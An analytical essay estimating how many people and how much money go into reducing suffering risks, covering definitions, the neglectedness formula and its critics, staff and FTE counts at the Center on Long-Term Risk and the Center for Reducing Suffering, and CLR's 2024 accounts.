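# Estimating how neglected work on suffering risks is

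## Suffering risks, neglectedness, and which work to count

Suffering risks (s-risks) are risks of events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Most people who write about them belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money, or to small research groups close to it. They worry about futures in which humans, or AI systems they have built, spread through space and create vast numbers of minds that suffer. Many say that hardly anyone works on the problem, and treat this as a reason for more people to start.

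Checking whether work on suffering risks is neglected requires deciding whom to count as working on them. Two honest people who decide differently can end up with a few dozen workers or with thousands.

### Definitions and types

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), written by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity that works on s-risks from advanced AI, defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Later guides repeat this definition. "Significant" here means significant relative to the expected future suffering that our actions could affect. The more of that suffering we expect, the more an event has to add to qualify as an s-risk.

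Their example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. They call this an s-risk but not an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, has come across several definitions of s-risks, and its profile *'S-risks'* (Hilton, 2022) discusses two. On the looser definition, an s-risk is a chance of vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far. 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future will contain some suffering, and possible that it will contain suffering on that scale. On the stricter definition, an s-risk is a chance of an outcome so bad that extinction would be better. 80,000 Hours guesses that such outcomes are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction, and says this is part of why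 it focuses on extinction.

The choice of reading changes who belongs in a count. Anyone who weighs happiness and suffering about equally will deny that the future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings among 10³⁵ happy ones is worse than extinction. So a researcher trying to protect a miserable minority in an otherwise flourishing civilisation works on s-risks in Althaus and Gloor's sense, but not on the stricter reading. Althaus and Gloor's wording seems the better basis for a count, mainly because people in the field use it to describe their work.

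*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by cause. Tobias Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), the other small organisation that works on the subject. An agential s-risk arises when somebody intends harm, for example when one side in an escalating war threatens to cause mass suffering to make the other side yield. An incidental s-risk is a side effect. An advanced AI system might run enormous numbers of simulated minds to predict how other agents will behave, and those minds might be able to suffer. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent, for example if animals lived and suffered in the wild on many planets. If humans had brought the animals there while making the planets habitable, Baumann would class the s-risk as incidental. He finds natural s-risks the least worrying of the three, since nobody has observed any alien life.

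Baumann does not count factory farming as an s-risk, though this literature often cites it as a precedent. He holds that an event would have to cause several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now to qualify.

### What neglectedness measures

Effective altruists often compare problems by their scale, their tractability and their neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the grantmaker Coefficient Giving with the first version and gives each factor a quantitative meaning. (80,000 Hours prefers the word "solvability" to "tractability".) The essay *Against neglectedness*, which is a critique of the framework, writes the factors out as fractions:

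- scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources

Multiplying the scale, tractability and neglectedness terms gives good done ÷ extra unit of resources. "% of the problem solved" cancels because it is the denominator of the scale term and the numerator of the tractability term, and "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness. The unit can be a dollar or, as *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out, an hour of a researcher's time.

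Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people work on a problem, so one more person raises the workforce by 0.5%. Suppose also that each 1% increase in the workforce solves 0.02% of the problem, and that solving 1% of the problem is worth 1,000 units of good. The extra person then achieves 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 units. If 2,000 people already worked on the problem and the other assumptions stayed the same, the extra person would raise the workforce by only 0.05% and achieve 1 unit.

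If a problem already receives R units of resources, one more unit increases the total by 100/R per cent. The neglectedness term is this percentage, which depends only on R, so every other consideration has to go into scale or tractability.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on tractability. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a similar formula from a model of research problems and gave tractability some mathematical meaning. 80,000 Hours at first scored tractability qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* explains its later switch to using the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve.

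When R is used to compare problems on 80,000 Hours' scale, missing a few part-timers will not matter much, but leaving out or wrongly including a whole neighbouring field could. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale on which two points stand for a factor of ten, so a problem with ten full-time staff gets 10 points for neglectedness and one with a hundred gets 8. Miscounting the staff by a factor of two therefore moves the score by about 0.6 points, while 80,000 Hours regards a difference of 3 points or less between two problems' total scores as more like a close call.

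R does not measure the quality of the work. *Against neglectedness* gives the example of climate activists who campaign for nuclear power and others who campaign against it. Even if their efforts cancelled out perfectly, both would add to the total, and climate change would look less neglected. R also does not show how much effort the problem will attract later, or why it attracts so little now. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. Ageing may be neglected for good reasons, since many scientists avoid it because they think its causes are very hard to do anything about. S-risks could be a mixed case. Some people have never heard of them, and others, including 80,000 Hours, have thought about them and judged the worst ones improbable.

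*Against neglectedness* goes further and calls the framework useless as it stands. It argues that if the middle terms cancel, their real values are irrelevant, and one could put any quantity in both the numerator and the denominator and get the same result. The neglectedness term also requires dividing by zero when nobody works on the problem, and it can fall while a person's contribution rises. For example, a donor who gives $100 to a charity that has received $100,000 increases its resources by 0.1%, while a donor who gives $200 to one that has received $1,000,000 increases them by 0.02%.

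The essay is right about the cancelling, but this is a weaker objection than it suggests. The formula is a definition, so it can't be evidence for anything. People use it because "what share of this problem would twice the staff solve?" is sometimes easier to answer than "how much good would I do?" The division by zero doesn't arise for s-risks, since some people do work on them. The example of the two donors is still a fair warning. A small R makes a problem attractive only given a view about scale, tractability and how quickly returns diminish, and people who call s-risks neglected don't always give one.

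### Where the claim of neglect comes from

Althaus and Gloor credit the writer Brian Tomasik with more or less coining "suffering risks" in 2013, and in 2016 they put "A Neglected Priority" in their subtitle. They explained the neglect by saying that people avoid thinking about horrors, don't know how astronomical suffering could come about, and place too much trust in forecasts that don't allow for the unforeseen. As evidence of the neglect, they wrote that CLR was the only organisation with suffering risks as its main focus.

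Althaus and Gloor partly retract this in a footnote, where they acknowledge that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two institutes that studied risks from advanced AI, also put significant effort into reducing s-risks. They still claim that s-risks receive only a very small share of all the effort that goes into shaping the long-term future, but they don't give a figure for that share.

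Daniel (2017) gave the concession more prominence in *S-risks*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston on behalf of the Foundational Research Institute (later renamed CLR). He said s-risk is "clearly not totally neglected" because some work on AI safety and AI policy reduces it along with the risk of extinction, which meant that some of the two AI institutes' work counted. But he argued that s-risks get much less attention than extinction and less than they deserve, especially when it comes to interventions that wouldn't also reduce other existential risks. He knew of no other effective altruist organisation that explicitly focused on them. In the same year, Baumann (2017) wrote that few people actively worked on s-risks, so one could still expect to find easy wins.

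Daniel represented the organisation he was describing as unique, and CLR published Althaus and Gloor's article. Both texts include nearly the same line about the organisation filling an important niche in which there is plenty of room for others. That line is a recruiting pitch as well as an observation. It may well be true, and insiders presumably know their own small field better than anyone, but they may not know about work outside it. *ITN 201*, an essay on how estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) go wrong, uses the term "insider's curse" for this tendency to overlook investment from unfamiliar sources.

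In its September 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks. By 2026 it was listing s-risks among its "emerging priorities", but the profile still had the same date.

In CLR's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni calls s-risks very neglected, but allows that the best ways to reduce them may coincide with what people already do for other reasons, in which case they are less neglected in practice than they look. His example is reducing political polarisation, which arguably reduces s-risks and which plenty of people already work on because they want better government.

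The literature contains separate claims about organisations, proportions and people. The claims about organisations and people apply only to those that explicitly aim to reduce suffering risks. None of these authors says how counting differently would affect their claims.

### Three rules for deciding what counts

One option is to count people by stated purpose, including anyone whose employer, grant or project description gives reducing s-risks as the aim. 80,000 Hours used this rule for its figure, and it resembles what they elsewhere call "direct effort", the effort of groups consciously focused on a problem. The rule's main advantage is that two people who apply it to the same staff list will mostly agree.

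The estimate does depend on vocabulary, however. Someone could make the field look empty by counting only work that uses the exact words, or full by counting every institute that mentions s-risks once in a long list of concerns. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page gives the goal as addressing "worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI". That sentence doesn't mention suffering, so a literal search that relied on it could miss most of the field. Other people may avoid the term deliberately. Daniel worried that s-risks would strike outsiders as too weird to support, which is a reason to describe the same work in blander language.

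Counting by type of activity means listing the kinds of work that reduce s-risks and including everyone who does them, whatever their purpose. For example, 80,000 Hours mentions cooperative AI, which is research on how to prevent bad outcomes from AI systems' dealings with one another or with people. Baumann recommends research on extortion and escalating conflict, international cooperation, keeping people with sadistic or psychopathic traits out of power, and moral circle expansion, which means persuading people to extend moral concern to animals and digital minds. This method also counts the opponents of polarisation whom DiGiovanni describes, who may never have heard of s-risks.

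The estimate then depends on which work is on the list. If the list is too short, the estimator makes the mistake *ITN 201* calls "methodology myopia" and counts only the approach that shares its name with the problem. If the categories are too broad, the estimate includes people who contribute nothing to the field. "AI safety" is too broad, because 80,000 Hours considers only some of the AI work it recommends to be directly relevant to s-risks. "Existential risk" would be worse, because it also covers work like disaster shelters and protection against deadly pandemics. Daniel observes that these may make humanity more likely to survive but, to a first approximation, don't change how the future goes if it does.

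Counting work by its expected effect is the most defensible rule in theory and the hardest to apply. This rule weights each person's work by how much it reduces s-risks, whatever the work's purpose or type. The case for the rule is that progress often comes from people trying to do something else. In an example from 80,000 Hours, research aimed directly at the causes of ageing receives little money, but most of the progress on ageing probably comes from the much larger body of general biomedical research. 80,000 Hours also admits that indirect efforts are hard to measure and even harder to adjust for usefulness. For s-risks, there are no outcomes to measure against, since the events may be centuries away.

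Counting people by the expected effect of their work can give almost any total, because so little constrains the estimates. Counting each of a million diplomats and civil servants as one ten-thousandth of an s-risk researcher adds a hundred people to the field, while counting every uncertain effect as zero adds none. The effects may also be negative, so the count would sometimes have to subtract people. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering, extinction and the absence of future value together, partly because measures against one of these may make another more likely.

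An estimator can go wrong under any of these rules by changing the problem halfway through. *ITN 201* describes an estimator who works out how valuable it would be if the world's key institutions made saner decisions, and then counts only the people whose job is "improving institutional decision-making". The value is for a much broader problem than the head count. The same mistake with s-risks would be to describe the stakes as astronomical suffering from any cause and then count only the handful of researchers who study conflict between AI systems. 80,000 Hours insists that scale and neglectedness have to refer to the same problem.

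*ITN 201* also describes a subtler version, the "cause-stuffing pump", in which someone widens the definition of a modest problem to include others that are a thousand times more important, almost untouched and more or less hopeless. Scale rises by a factor of a thousand, while neglectedness hardly changes. Many estimators assume that tractability varies between problems by a factor of a hundred at most, so they lower it by no more than that. The widened problem then looks ten times better than the original, even though the next donation would go to exactly the same place. S-risks seem especially exposed to this because Baumann's typology allows for unknown s-risks and for suffering spread across many planets. Althaus and Gloor's restriction to suffering that we can influence offers some protection if people remember to apply it.

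### Four cases

The rules give different answers for most people whose work has any bearing on s-risks. Here are four invented but ordinary examples.

| Person | By stated purpose | By type of activity | By expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLR researcher on AI bargaining | Included | Included | Included in full |
| AI laboratory employee who studies malicious model behaviour | Excluded, unless the project names s-risks | Included if the list covers harmful AI motives | Included in part |
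| Campaigner against factory farming | Excluded | Included if the list covers moral circle expansion | Included in part, perhaps with a minus sign |
| Scholar of war | Excluded | Included if the list covers conflict prevention | Included in very small part |

The CLR researcher clearly counts. One of CLR's priorities is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave no side worse off than it would otherwise have been. These changes are meant to keep conflicts between powerful systems from ending in disaster, and threats and conflict are a standard route to agential s-risks. The purpose rule would exclude this researcher only if it were read far too literally.

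The laboratory employee is harder to classify. DiGiovanni lists AI systems that deliberately create suffering among the possible sources of s-risks, so a project on why models sometimes behave maliciously looks relevant. But the laboratory may be paying for it to keep its products from harming or embarrassing customers. The employee may have taken the job out of private concern about s-risks, but an estimator who tried to count private motives would have to interview everyone in the industry. It seems better to go by the project's stated purpose. As for effects, Daniel points out that AI safety work can matter much more for one kind of risk than for another. In his toy example, a guarantee that a superintelligent AI shuts down after a thousand years would do little against extinction but would rule out the s-risks that last longest. An estimator would need to know the details of the employee's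 project, not just the job title, to tell whether it has a comparable effect on the risk of extreme suffering.

Campaigners against factory farms want to help animals that are alive now or soon will be, and present-day farming falls short of an s-risk on Baumann's definition. The argument for including these campaigners is that a society that learns to care about chickens may later care about digital minds. In 2017, Baumann listed moral circle expansion as a promising intervention. But the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes a piece titled "Moral circle expansion might increase future suffering". Since the organisation Baumann co-founded has published doubts about whether moral circle expansion reduces suffering, an outside estimator should hesitate before adding the whole animal movement to the total.

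The scholar of war's work might be relevant because Daniel and Baumann both think international cooperation could reduce s-risks, and Baumann thinks it could do so by preventing arms races over AI. A study of how rival states avoid such races might help a little, but a study of medieval sieges almost certainly won't. Someone estimating neglectedness by counting types of activity could easily include both.

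A workable estimate has to combine the rules. Dedicated work is work whose stated purpose is to reduce s-risks, and among the four people only the CLR researcher does it. Related work has another purpose, such as AI safety or animal welfare, but may also reduce s-risks. The estimator uses the type of activity to choose which bodies of related work to examine, and accounts for expected effect with an overlap weight, which is the estimator's judgment of how much one unit of related work is worth as a fraction of a unit of dedicated work. With a weight of 0.1, ten laboratory employees add as much to the total as one CLR researcher. The researcher's weight is set to 1 by convention to define the unit, and does not indicate whether research on AI bargaining will succeed.

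An overlap weight has to fit the group it is applied to. If 100 of 1,000 AI safety researchers do work half as useful against s-risks as dedicated work, and the other 900 contribute nothing, the field is equivalent to 50 dedicated researchers. An estimator can get this figure by counting the 100 at a weight of 0.5 or all 1,000 at a weight of 0.05. Applying the 0.5 weight to all 1,000 would wrongly give 500.

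The choice between dedicated and weighted work also affects the tractability term. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and compensates by expecting less from doubling it when other people have already found many of the good ideas. It also accepts a weighted count, provided the estimator then considers what doubling the weighted effort would achieve. Someone who counts only dedicated workers and then judges tractability as if nobody else had worked on the problem will overestimate the value of the next researcher.

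## Counting the people who work on suffering risks

The best-known head count is 80,000 Hours' figure of fewer than 50 people. The figure was still on its page in October 2025, and the newest s-risk profile it listed in November 2026 was from September 2022. So the number people quote in 2026 seems to be four years old.

80,000 Hours doesn't explain how it got the figure. In the body of the profile, it introduces the figure with "We think" and counts people who work "explicitly" on reducing s-risks. The summary at the top omits both qualifications, so anyone who quotes it presents a guess about dedicated workers as a fact about everyone who works on s-risks. The figure is also an upper limit, and it counts people, whereas the neglectedness formula needs an amount of work. Someone who spends one day a week on s-risks counts as one person but only 0.2 of a full-time equivalent (FTE). One FTE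 is one person working full time for a year, or several part-timers whose work adds up to that.

The names from 2022 give some idea of whom 80,000 Hours might have counted. In its review of that year, Center on Long-Term Risk (2022) named ten researchers who had worked there at some point and reported nine summer fellows and ten people with grants from its fund. These were 28 people, because Mia Taylor was a fellow before she joined the staff. Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann, the founders of CRS, bring the count to 30. A total below 50 leaves room for up to 19 more, such as operations staff and independent researchers, so the figure is plausible as a head count.

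The amount of work was much smaller. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* for 2023 gave an average of 9 staff for the previous period. This may be too low, because that period began in July 2021 and the charity took over CLR's operations only at the end of the year. Nine fellows add 1.5 FTE if they stayed for two months each, as fellows did in later years. Five of the grants paid for research projects with stated lengths totaling 26 months, or about 2.2 FTE. If Vinding and Baumann both worked full time, the total for 2022 was about 15 FTE.

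### Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is the larger of the two organisations and publishes audited accounts. Its *Annual report and financial statements* for 2024 gives an average of 17 staff, up from 13 in 2023 (12.7 before rounding). Both figures count part-timers pro rata, so they should be close to full-time equivalents. The *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry in the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales also lists 17 employees for 2024, but charities supply those numbers themselves, so the entry doesn't independently confirm the accounts.

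But CLR's staff costs fell from £937,419 to £856,649 over the same year, so the average cost per member of staff fell by almost a third, from about £73,800 to £50,400. CLR doesn't explain this in the accounts.

Summer fellows can't explain the whole increase of 4.3. CLR had ten fellows for two months each in both 2023 and 2024, which amounts to 1.7 FTE a year. They would raise the average only if CLR counted them in 2024 but not in 2023, and even then they would explain less than half of the increase.

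Short contracts are a more likely explanation for CLR's average of 17 staff in 2024. The trustees say its community-building work shrank partly because temporary contracts ended late that year. The number of staff earning £60,000 or more also fell, from nine in 2023 to five in 2024. Taking the midpoint of each pay band in the accounts, those five earned about £335,000 in total, which leaves roughly £416,000 in salaries for the other 12, or £35,000 each. The same calculation for 2023 gives £56,000 each for the 3.7 FTE outside the top bands. An average of 17 is therefore possible if CLR replaced several senior people with a larger number of junior or temporary ones.

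It's also possible that the 17 is a mistake. The note to the accounts that contains it has at least one error. It gives the total pay of CLR's senior managers in 2023 as £296,844, but the previous year's accounts give that amount for 2022 and £264,068 for 2023. Somebody apparently copied the wrong column, and the auditors didn't catch it. If staff had cost as much per head in 2024 as in 2023, the 2024 wage bill would have paid for 11.6 of them. A range of 12 to 17 seems safest for 2024.

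Both ends of the range are out of date because many people have left CLR. Amrit Sidhu-Brar stopped running operations in June 2024, and his successor, Harry Day, stayed until December. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. According to *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, he had become increasingly convinced that nobody can tell whether interventions against s-risks reduce expected suffering or increase it. The other researchers on the conceptual team had come to a similar view, though the remaining staff and the board had not. Mia Taylor, who took over as research director, left in August 2025.

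The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) says the departures of 2024 and 2025 significantly affected community building. CLR hired one of its summer fellows, Daniel Tan, as an empirical researcher. For 2026, it planned to recruit three to five more people: one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator.

By November 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page listed nine staff. Two do conceptual research, four do empirical research, and the other three are the managing director, an operations manager and a research community manager. The research community manager seems to be the coordinator CLR wanted to hire. Tan was no longer listed. CLR has therefore gained and lost staff since the fundraiser, and is much smaller than it was in 2024. Using the 17 from the latest of these accounts would overstate its current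 size by almost a factor of two.

All nine count as dedicated by the test of stated purpose, though one could object to including them all. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* assigned most of the research effort to experiments with large language models, on a topic CLR chose because it would make sense to outsiders. Its empirical team studies how models pick up malicious personas in training, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published follow-up work on the same phenomenon. An outsider who saw only the papers would probably classify them as ordinary AI safety. But CLR says it does this research because it finds malicious personas especially worrying from an s-risk perspective. Doubts like Clifton's don't affect the count, which measures effort and not success.

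### Staff at the Center for Reducing Suffering

CRS is smaller and publishes less about its staff. In a fundraising post, Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) announced that four people had joined Vinding, Baumann and Alistair Webster, for a total of seven. When a reader asked how seven people could live on such a low budget, a co-founder answered that many worked part-time, so CRS had only around 5 FTE. He added that he didn't need a regular salary and that CRS generally paid moderately.

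Without that question, an outside estimator would probably have put the number at seven. The reply also shows why one can't work out the size of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) from its budget alone. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) says that $200,000 would support the equivalent of three full-time team members. Dividing the budget by salaries would therefore give about three, which leaves out the co-founder's unpaid work and perhaps that of others.

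In July 2026 the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page again listed seven people besides the advisers. Ada Sevimli, one of the four recruits of 2025, was no longer listed, and the page now included Simon Knutsson, who works part-time on specific texts for the website. David Veldran is doing a PhD at the University of Pittsburgh, and Webster works for CRS as a consultant. If these three add up to about one FTE and the other four work close to full time on average, CRS has between 4 and 5 FTE. If Baumann or Vinding spends much of the week on something else, it has fewer. A reasonable central guess is four FTE, with a range of three to five.

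### Grantees, affiliates and other organisations

80,000 Hours names only CLR and CRS as key organisations in the field. Beyond them the evidence gets thin quickly.

CLR's team page lists four research affiliates. James Faville works on topics including conflict between AI systems, and Niki Dupuis connects CLR's theoretical work to concrete stories about how advanced AI might arrive. John Massey is a generalist who challenges existing interventions. Matthew Hampton researches worst-case AI risks while studying for a master's degree in Chicago. CLR doesn't give their hours, but half-time seems a fair guess, for a total of 2 FTE.

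CLR also supports people through its fund. In 2024 it made three grants itself and recommended four more, which another charity paid out. One grant covered living expenses for an independent project on safe Pareto improvements, and another paid for a master's degree. Adding seven people to the total would therefore count a student's coursework as s-risk research.

The ten grants of 2022 show the same problem in more detail. Samuel Martin got six months to study whether work on AI conflict duplicates work on AI alignment. Another grantee spent two months on what moral uncertainty implies for prioritising s-risks. The other projects with a stated length were about simplicity bias in neural networks, a mathematical theory of learning and the chances that advanced AI will arrive soon. Only eight of the 26 months, or 0.7 FTE, went to questions that an outsider would recognise as about s-risks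 or AI conflict, though CLR may have had good s-risk reasons for supporting the others. Two grants without a stated length might add to this total, one for research on the ethics of spreading life to other planets and one that let a PhD student spend less time teaching and more on long-term wild animal suffering.

Funders also employ a few people who think about s-risks. David Althaus, who co-wrote the 2016 article that defined s-risks, later became a researcher and grantmaker at Polaris Ventures (now Macroscopic Ventures), with s-risks among his research interests. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors. Grantmakers at these funders presumably spend some hours each year on s-risk applications, though few would describe reducing s-risks as their job.

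Advisers are even harder to count. Caspar Oesterheld worked at CLR from 2016 to 2018 and still mentors its fellows, but he is now a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, where he helps run a laboratory on cooperation between AI systems. Reducing s-risks isn't the laboratory's declared aim, so its work counts as related.

### Interest and employment

Many more people take an interest in s-risks than work on them. In 2022 CLR had calls or meetings with over 150 people who might contribute to reducing s-risks, and guessed that five to ten of them could become very valuable members of its community. It also held a retreat with 33 participants, but that number isn't a minimum size for the field, because most of them could have been students, people with jobs elsewhere or people who were still undecided.

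CLR's introductory course had 23 participants in early 2024, who met online over six weeks to read and discuss CLR's thinking. If we assume that each of them put in five hours a week, they spent 690 hours, or about 0.4 of a working year, learning about s-risks rather than reducing them. CRS runs a similar course and invited applications for a second round, which was to start in February 2026 (Center for Reducing Suffering 2025). Someone who estimated the size of the field by adding up course participants each year would see fast growth even if nobody got a job in it.

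Summer fellows come closer to being workers, because they do supervised research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* had eight fellows and lasted eight weeks. Together, the fellows did about 1.2 FTE of work, compared with 1.7 for the ten fellows in 2024.

Few of CLR's summer fellows stay there. Of the 57 fellows from 2020 to 2025, three (Tristan Cook, Anthony DiGiovanni and Niels Warncke) were on its staff in November 2026, and two (Faville and Hampton) were affiliates. Several others had worked at CLR for a while after their fellowships. CLR has described the fellowship as a springboard to other organisations, including Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, and Rethink Priorities, a research group in the effective altruism movement. Former fellows may well reduce s-risks in those jobs, but few of them would belong in the dedicated count.

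### Errors that push the count up or down

Counting names can easily give too high a number. CLR's team page for 2026 lists 35 people, including trustees, advisers, affiliates, contractors and that year's fellows. CRS's lists nine. Baumann appears on both because he is also a trustee of CLR, and Brian Tomasik appears on both because he advises both organisations, so the 44 names represent 42 people. That total happens to fit "fewer than 50", but the staff among them amount to about 13 FTE.

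Removing Baumann's second entry leaves his count slightly off, because his FTE at CRS covers nearly all of his work but not his time on CLR's board. CLR doesn't pay its trustees, and board work usually takes only a few days a year. Somebody who is a fellow in July and an employee in October, as Taylor was in 2022, should count once for the year, with the months in both roles added together.

Another mistake is to count operations staff as researchers. Six of CLR's nine staff do research. At CRS, Vinding, Baumann, Veldran and Knutsson write, while others handle fundraising, partnerships and programmes. So the two organisations have around ten researchers, several of them part-time. A neglectedness estimate should still include the other staff, because people who arrange visas and payroll also use resources and make the research possible. But a count of all CLR's staff should not be compared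 with a count of only the researchers in another field. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives a figure of about 1,000 people working on AI alignment and control, and one should check whether it includes operations staff before comparing it with an s-risk total.

Other errors make the count too low. CLR said in 2022 that it was careful in how it communicated about s-risks, and that it hadn't shared a significant majority of its research on AI conflict with the people it was meant for. In 2025 it again kept much of its strategic research private. Staff lists include researchers whether or not they publish, but someone who searched for papers and counted their authors would miss a good part of the field. Both methods would miss people outside the two organisations who, out of caution, describe their s-risk work in blander terms, such as an employee of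 an AI company.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who works on AI safety, raised a broader objection to 80,000 Hours' similar count for AI risk, arguing that such counts discount researchers outside the community. The same worry applies here because nearly everyone counted so far comes from, or is funded by, two organisations with ties to effective altruism. The count could easily miss an academic philosopher who wrote about astronomical suffering but had never met anyone at CLR.

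Krueger's objection probably adds only a handful of people to a count of those dedicated to s-risks. Concern about AI risk has spread far beyond the movement, and a researcher can work on making AI systems safe without any contact with it. But far fewer people are likely to have arrived independently at the aim of preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, since the term "s-risk" and most of the literature come from the same small circle. The objection is much stronger against the conclusion that hardly anybody does anything useful about s-risks, because that also depends on related work.

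The 2022 retreat suggests an upper limit on how much work is done by people whom staff lists miss. If nine CLR staff attended, 24 of the 33 participants came from elsewhere. Some of those must have been fellows, grantees or CRS staff. Ten full-time workers would be a generous estimate for the work done by the rest and by people who never go to such events. Three seems more likely, given how few of CLR's contacts end up working on the problem. Both estimates are based only on this weak evidence.

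### Full-time equivalents in late 2026

The low estimate includes only staff of the two organisations and assumes that some of them work part-time. The high estimate assumes that CLR's affiliates work full-time and that many independent workers are hard to identify. The two estimates differ by a factor of about three, mostly because of people who aren't on any staff list. On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, this changes the neglectedness score by 0.9 points. Replacing 80,000 Hours' ceiling of 50 people with the central figure of 20 FTE would make s-risks look 0.8 points more neglected.

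| Group | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| CLR staff | 8 | 9 | 9 | Nine names on the team page of Center on Long-Term Risk; the low figure is a judgement that allows for part-time work |
| CLR summer fellows | 0 | 1 | 1 | Eight fellows for eight weeks, from Center on Long-Term Risk and Center on Long-Term Risk, rounded; the low figure treats them as trainees |
| CLR research affiliates | 0 | 2 | 4 | Four names from Center on Long-Term Risk; hours are a judgement |
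| CRS staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | High figure from Center for Reducing Suffering; the others are judgements based on the changes shown by Center for Reducing Suffering |
| Grantees | 0 | 1 | 2 | Judgement, based on the 2022 grants described by Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Independent researchers, academics, funders' staff and people who avoid the term | 0 | 3 | 10 | Judgement, with the retreat reported by Center on Long-Term Risk as a rough guide |
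| Total dedicated work | 11 | 20 | 31 | Sum |

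## Counting the money spent on suffering risks

Spending is a second way to measure how much work goes into reducing s-risks. It includes things a head count misses, such as computing time, and allows comparisons with problems whose size people usually give in dollars. But the same sum buys very different amounts of work at different organizations. In 2024 CLR spent more on its offices than on its staff, while one of CRS's founders doesn't need a regular salary.

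### Why spending is the right figure

A year's spending is the closest measure of R, the resources term in the neglectedness formula, because an organisation can receive income long before spending it on any work. Between July 2021 and the end of 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) took in £6.42m and spent £3.73m, so using its income would have overstated its activity by 72%. Income and spending can also move in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2024, CLR's income fell by 24% and its spending rose by 17%.

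CRS had a similar year in 2022, when the Center for Reducing Suffering received £171,067 in donations and spent £101,866.

Income isn't always new money. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity that kept collecting donations for CLR after it became independent. When EAF began to close down in 2024, it transferred donations it held to CLR, which recorded them as income, though some may have been given years earlier.

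Adding a charity's reserves to its spending would count the same money again when the charity spent it. CLR had £2.52m in the bank at the end of 2024, and including this in the year's spending would roughly double the total. Reserves help with forecasting, since a charity with a year's costs in the bank is unlikely to close soon. Pledges are even weaker evidence of spending, because a donor can withdraw a pledge or spread it over several years.

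Budgets list planned spending, and it isn't always clear what they include. In its 2023 accounts, the Center on Long-Term Risk based two reserve targets on its 2024 budget. One target put three months of operating expenses at £532,000, which implies £2.13m a year, but the other put twelve months at £2.82m. Actual spending was £2.36m.

### CLR's accounts for 2024

CLR's total spending seems to show steady growth. The Charity Commission lists £1.72m in CLR's first accounts, £2.01m in 2023 and £2.36m in 2024.

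The first figure, £1.72m, covers almost 18 months, from July 2021 to December 2022. Most of it presumably belongs to 2022, because EAF was still running the project until the end of 2021. Scaling it down to about £1.15m a year would therefore probably be a mistake.

The Center on Long-Term Risk breaks its 2024 spending down by type of cost:

| Type of cost | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
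| Staff | £856,649 | 36% |
| Rent and maintenance | £602,134 | 26% |
| Depreciation and impairment | £281,849 | 12% |
| Dilapidations | £115,000 | 5% |
| Grants | £137,486 | 6% |
| Everything else | £362,641 | 15% |
| Total | £2,355,759 | 100% |

Rent, depreciation and dilapidations add up to £998,983, or 42% of the total. Nearly all of this is the cost of premises, and much of it comes from CLR's decision to leave its London office at the end of 2024.

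Depreciation spreads the cost of a durable asset over the years it is used. CLR spent about £608,000 on fixed assets, mostly building improvements, in the period to December 2022, and would normally have written the improvements off at 25% a year. After deciding to leave, it had to write off the whole amount by the end of 2024. The £281,849 is made up of £127,951 of ordinary depreciation and £153,898 of impairment, the extra loss on fittings that CLR couldn't take with it. Only about £5,000 of the total relates to computers and other IT equipment. CLR had paid for nearly all of these assets before 2024.

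Dilapidations are the costs of returning a rented building to the condition the lease requires. The £115,000 was a provision, meaning that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) expected a bill of about that size but hadn't yet paid it. In the previous year's accounts, CLR had said it expected no other significant costs from the move.

Rent and maintenance are harder to explain. At the end of 2023, CLR had committed to £417,047 in lease payments for the following year, but it spent £185,000 more than that on rent and maintenance. CLR may have paid for two offices at once, or for repairs and service charges on top of the rent, but the accounts don't separate these.

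Taking out all three items leaves £1.36m. This slightly understates the cost of the work of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), because its staff still need an office. At the end of 2024, CLR was committed to £57,600 in lease payments for the coming year. Adding that back gives £1.41m, or 60% of the published total. The £57,600 is a minimum, and CLR may have had to extend the lease partway through the year, but doubling the rent would only raise the estimate to £1.47m.

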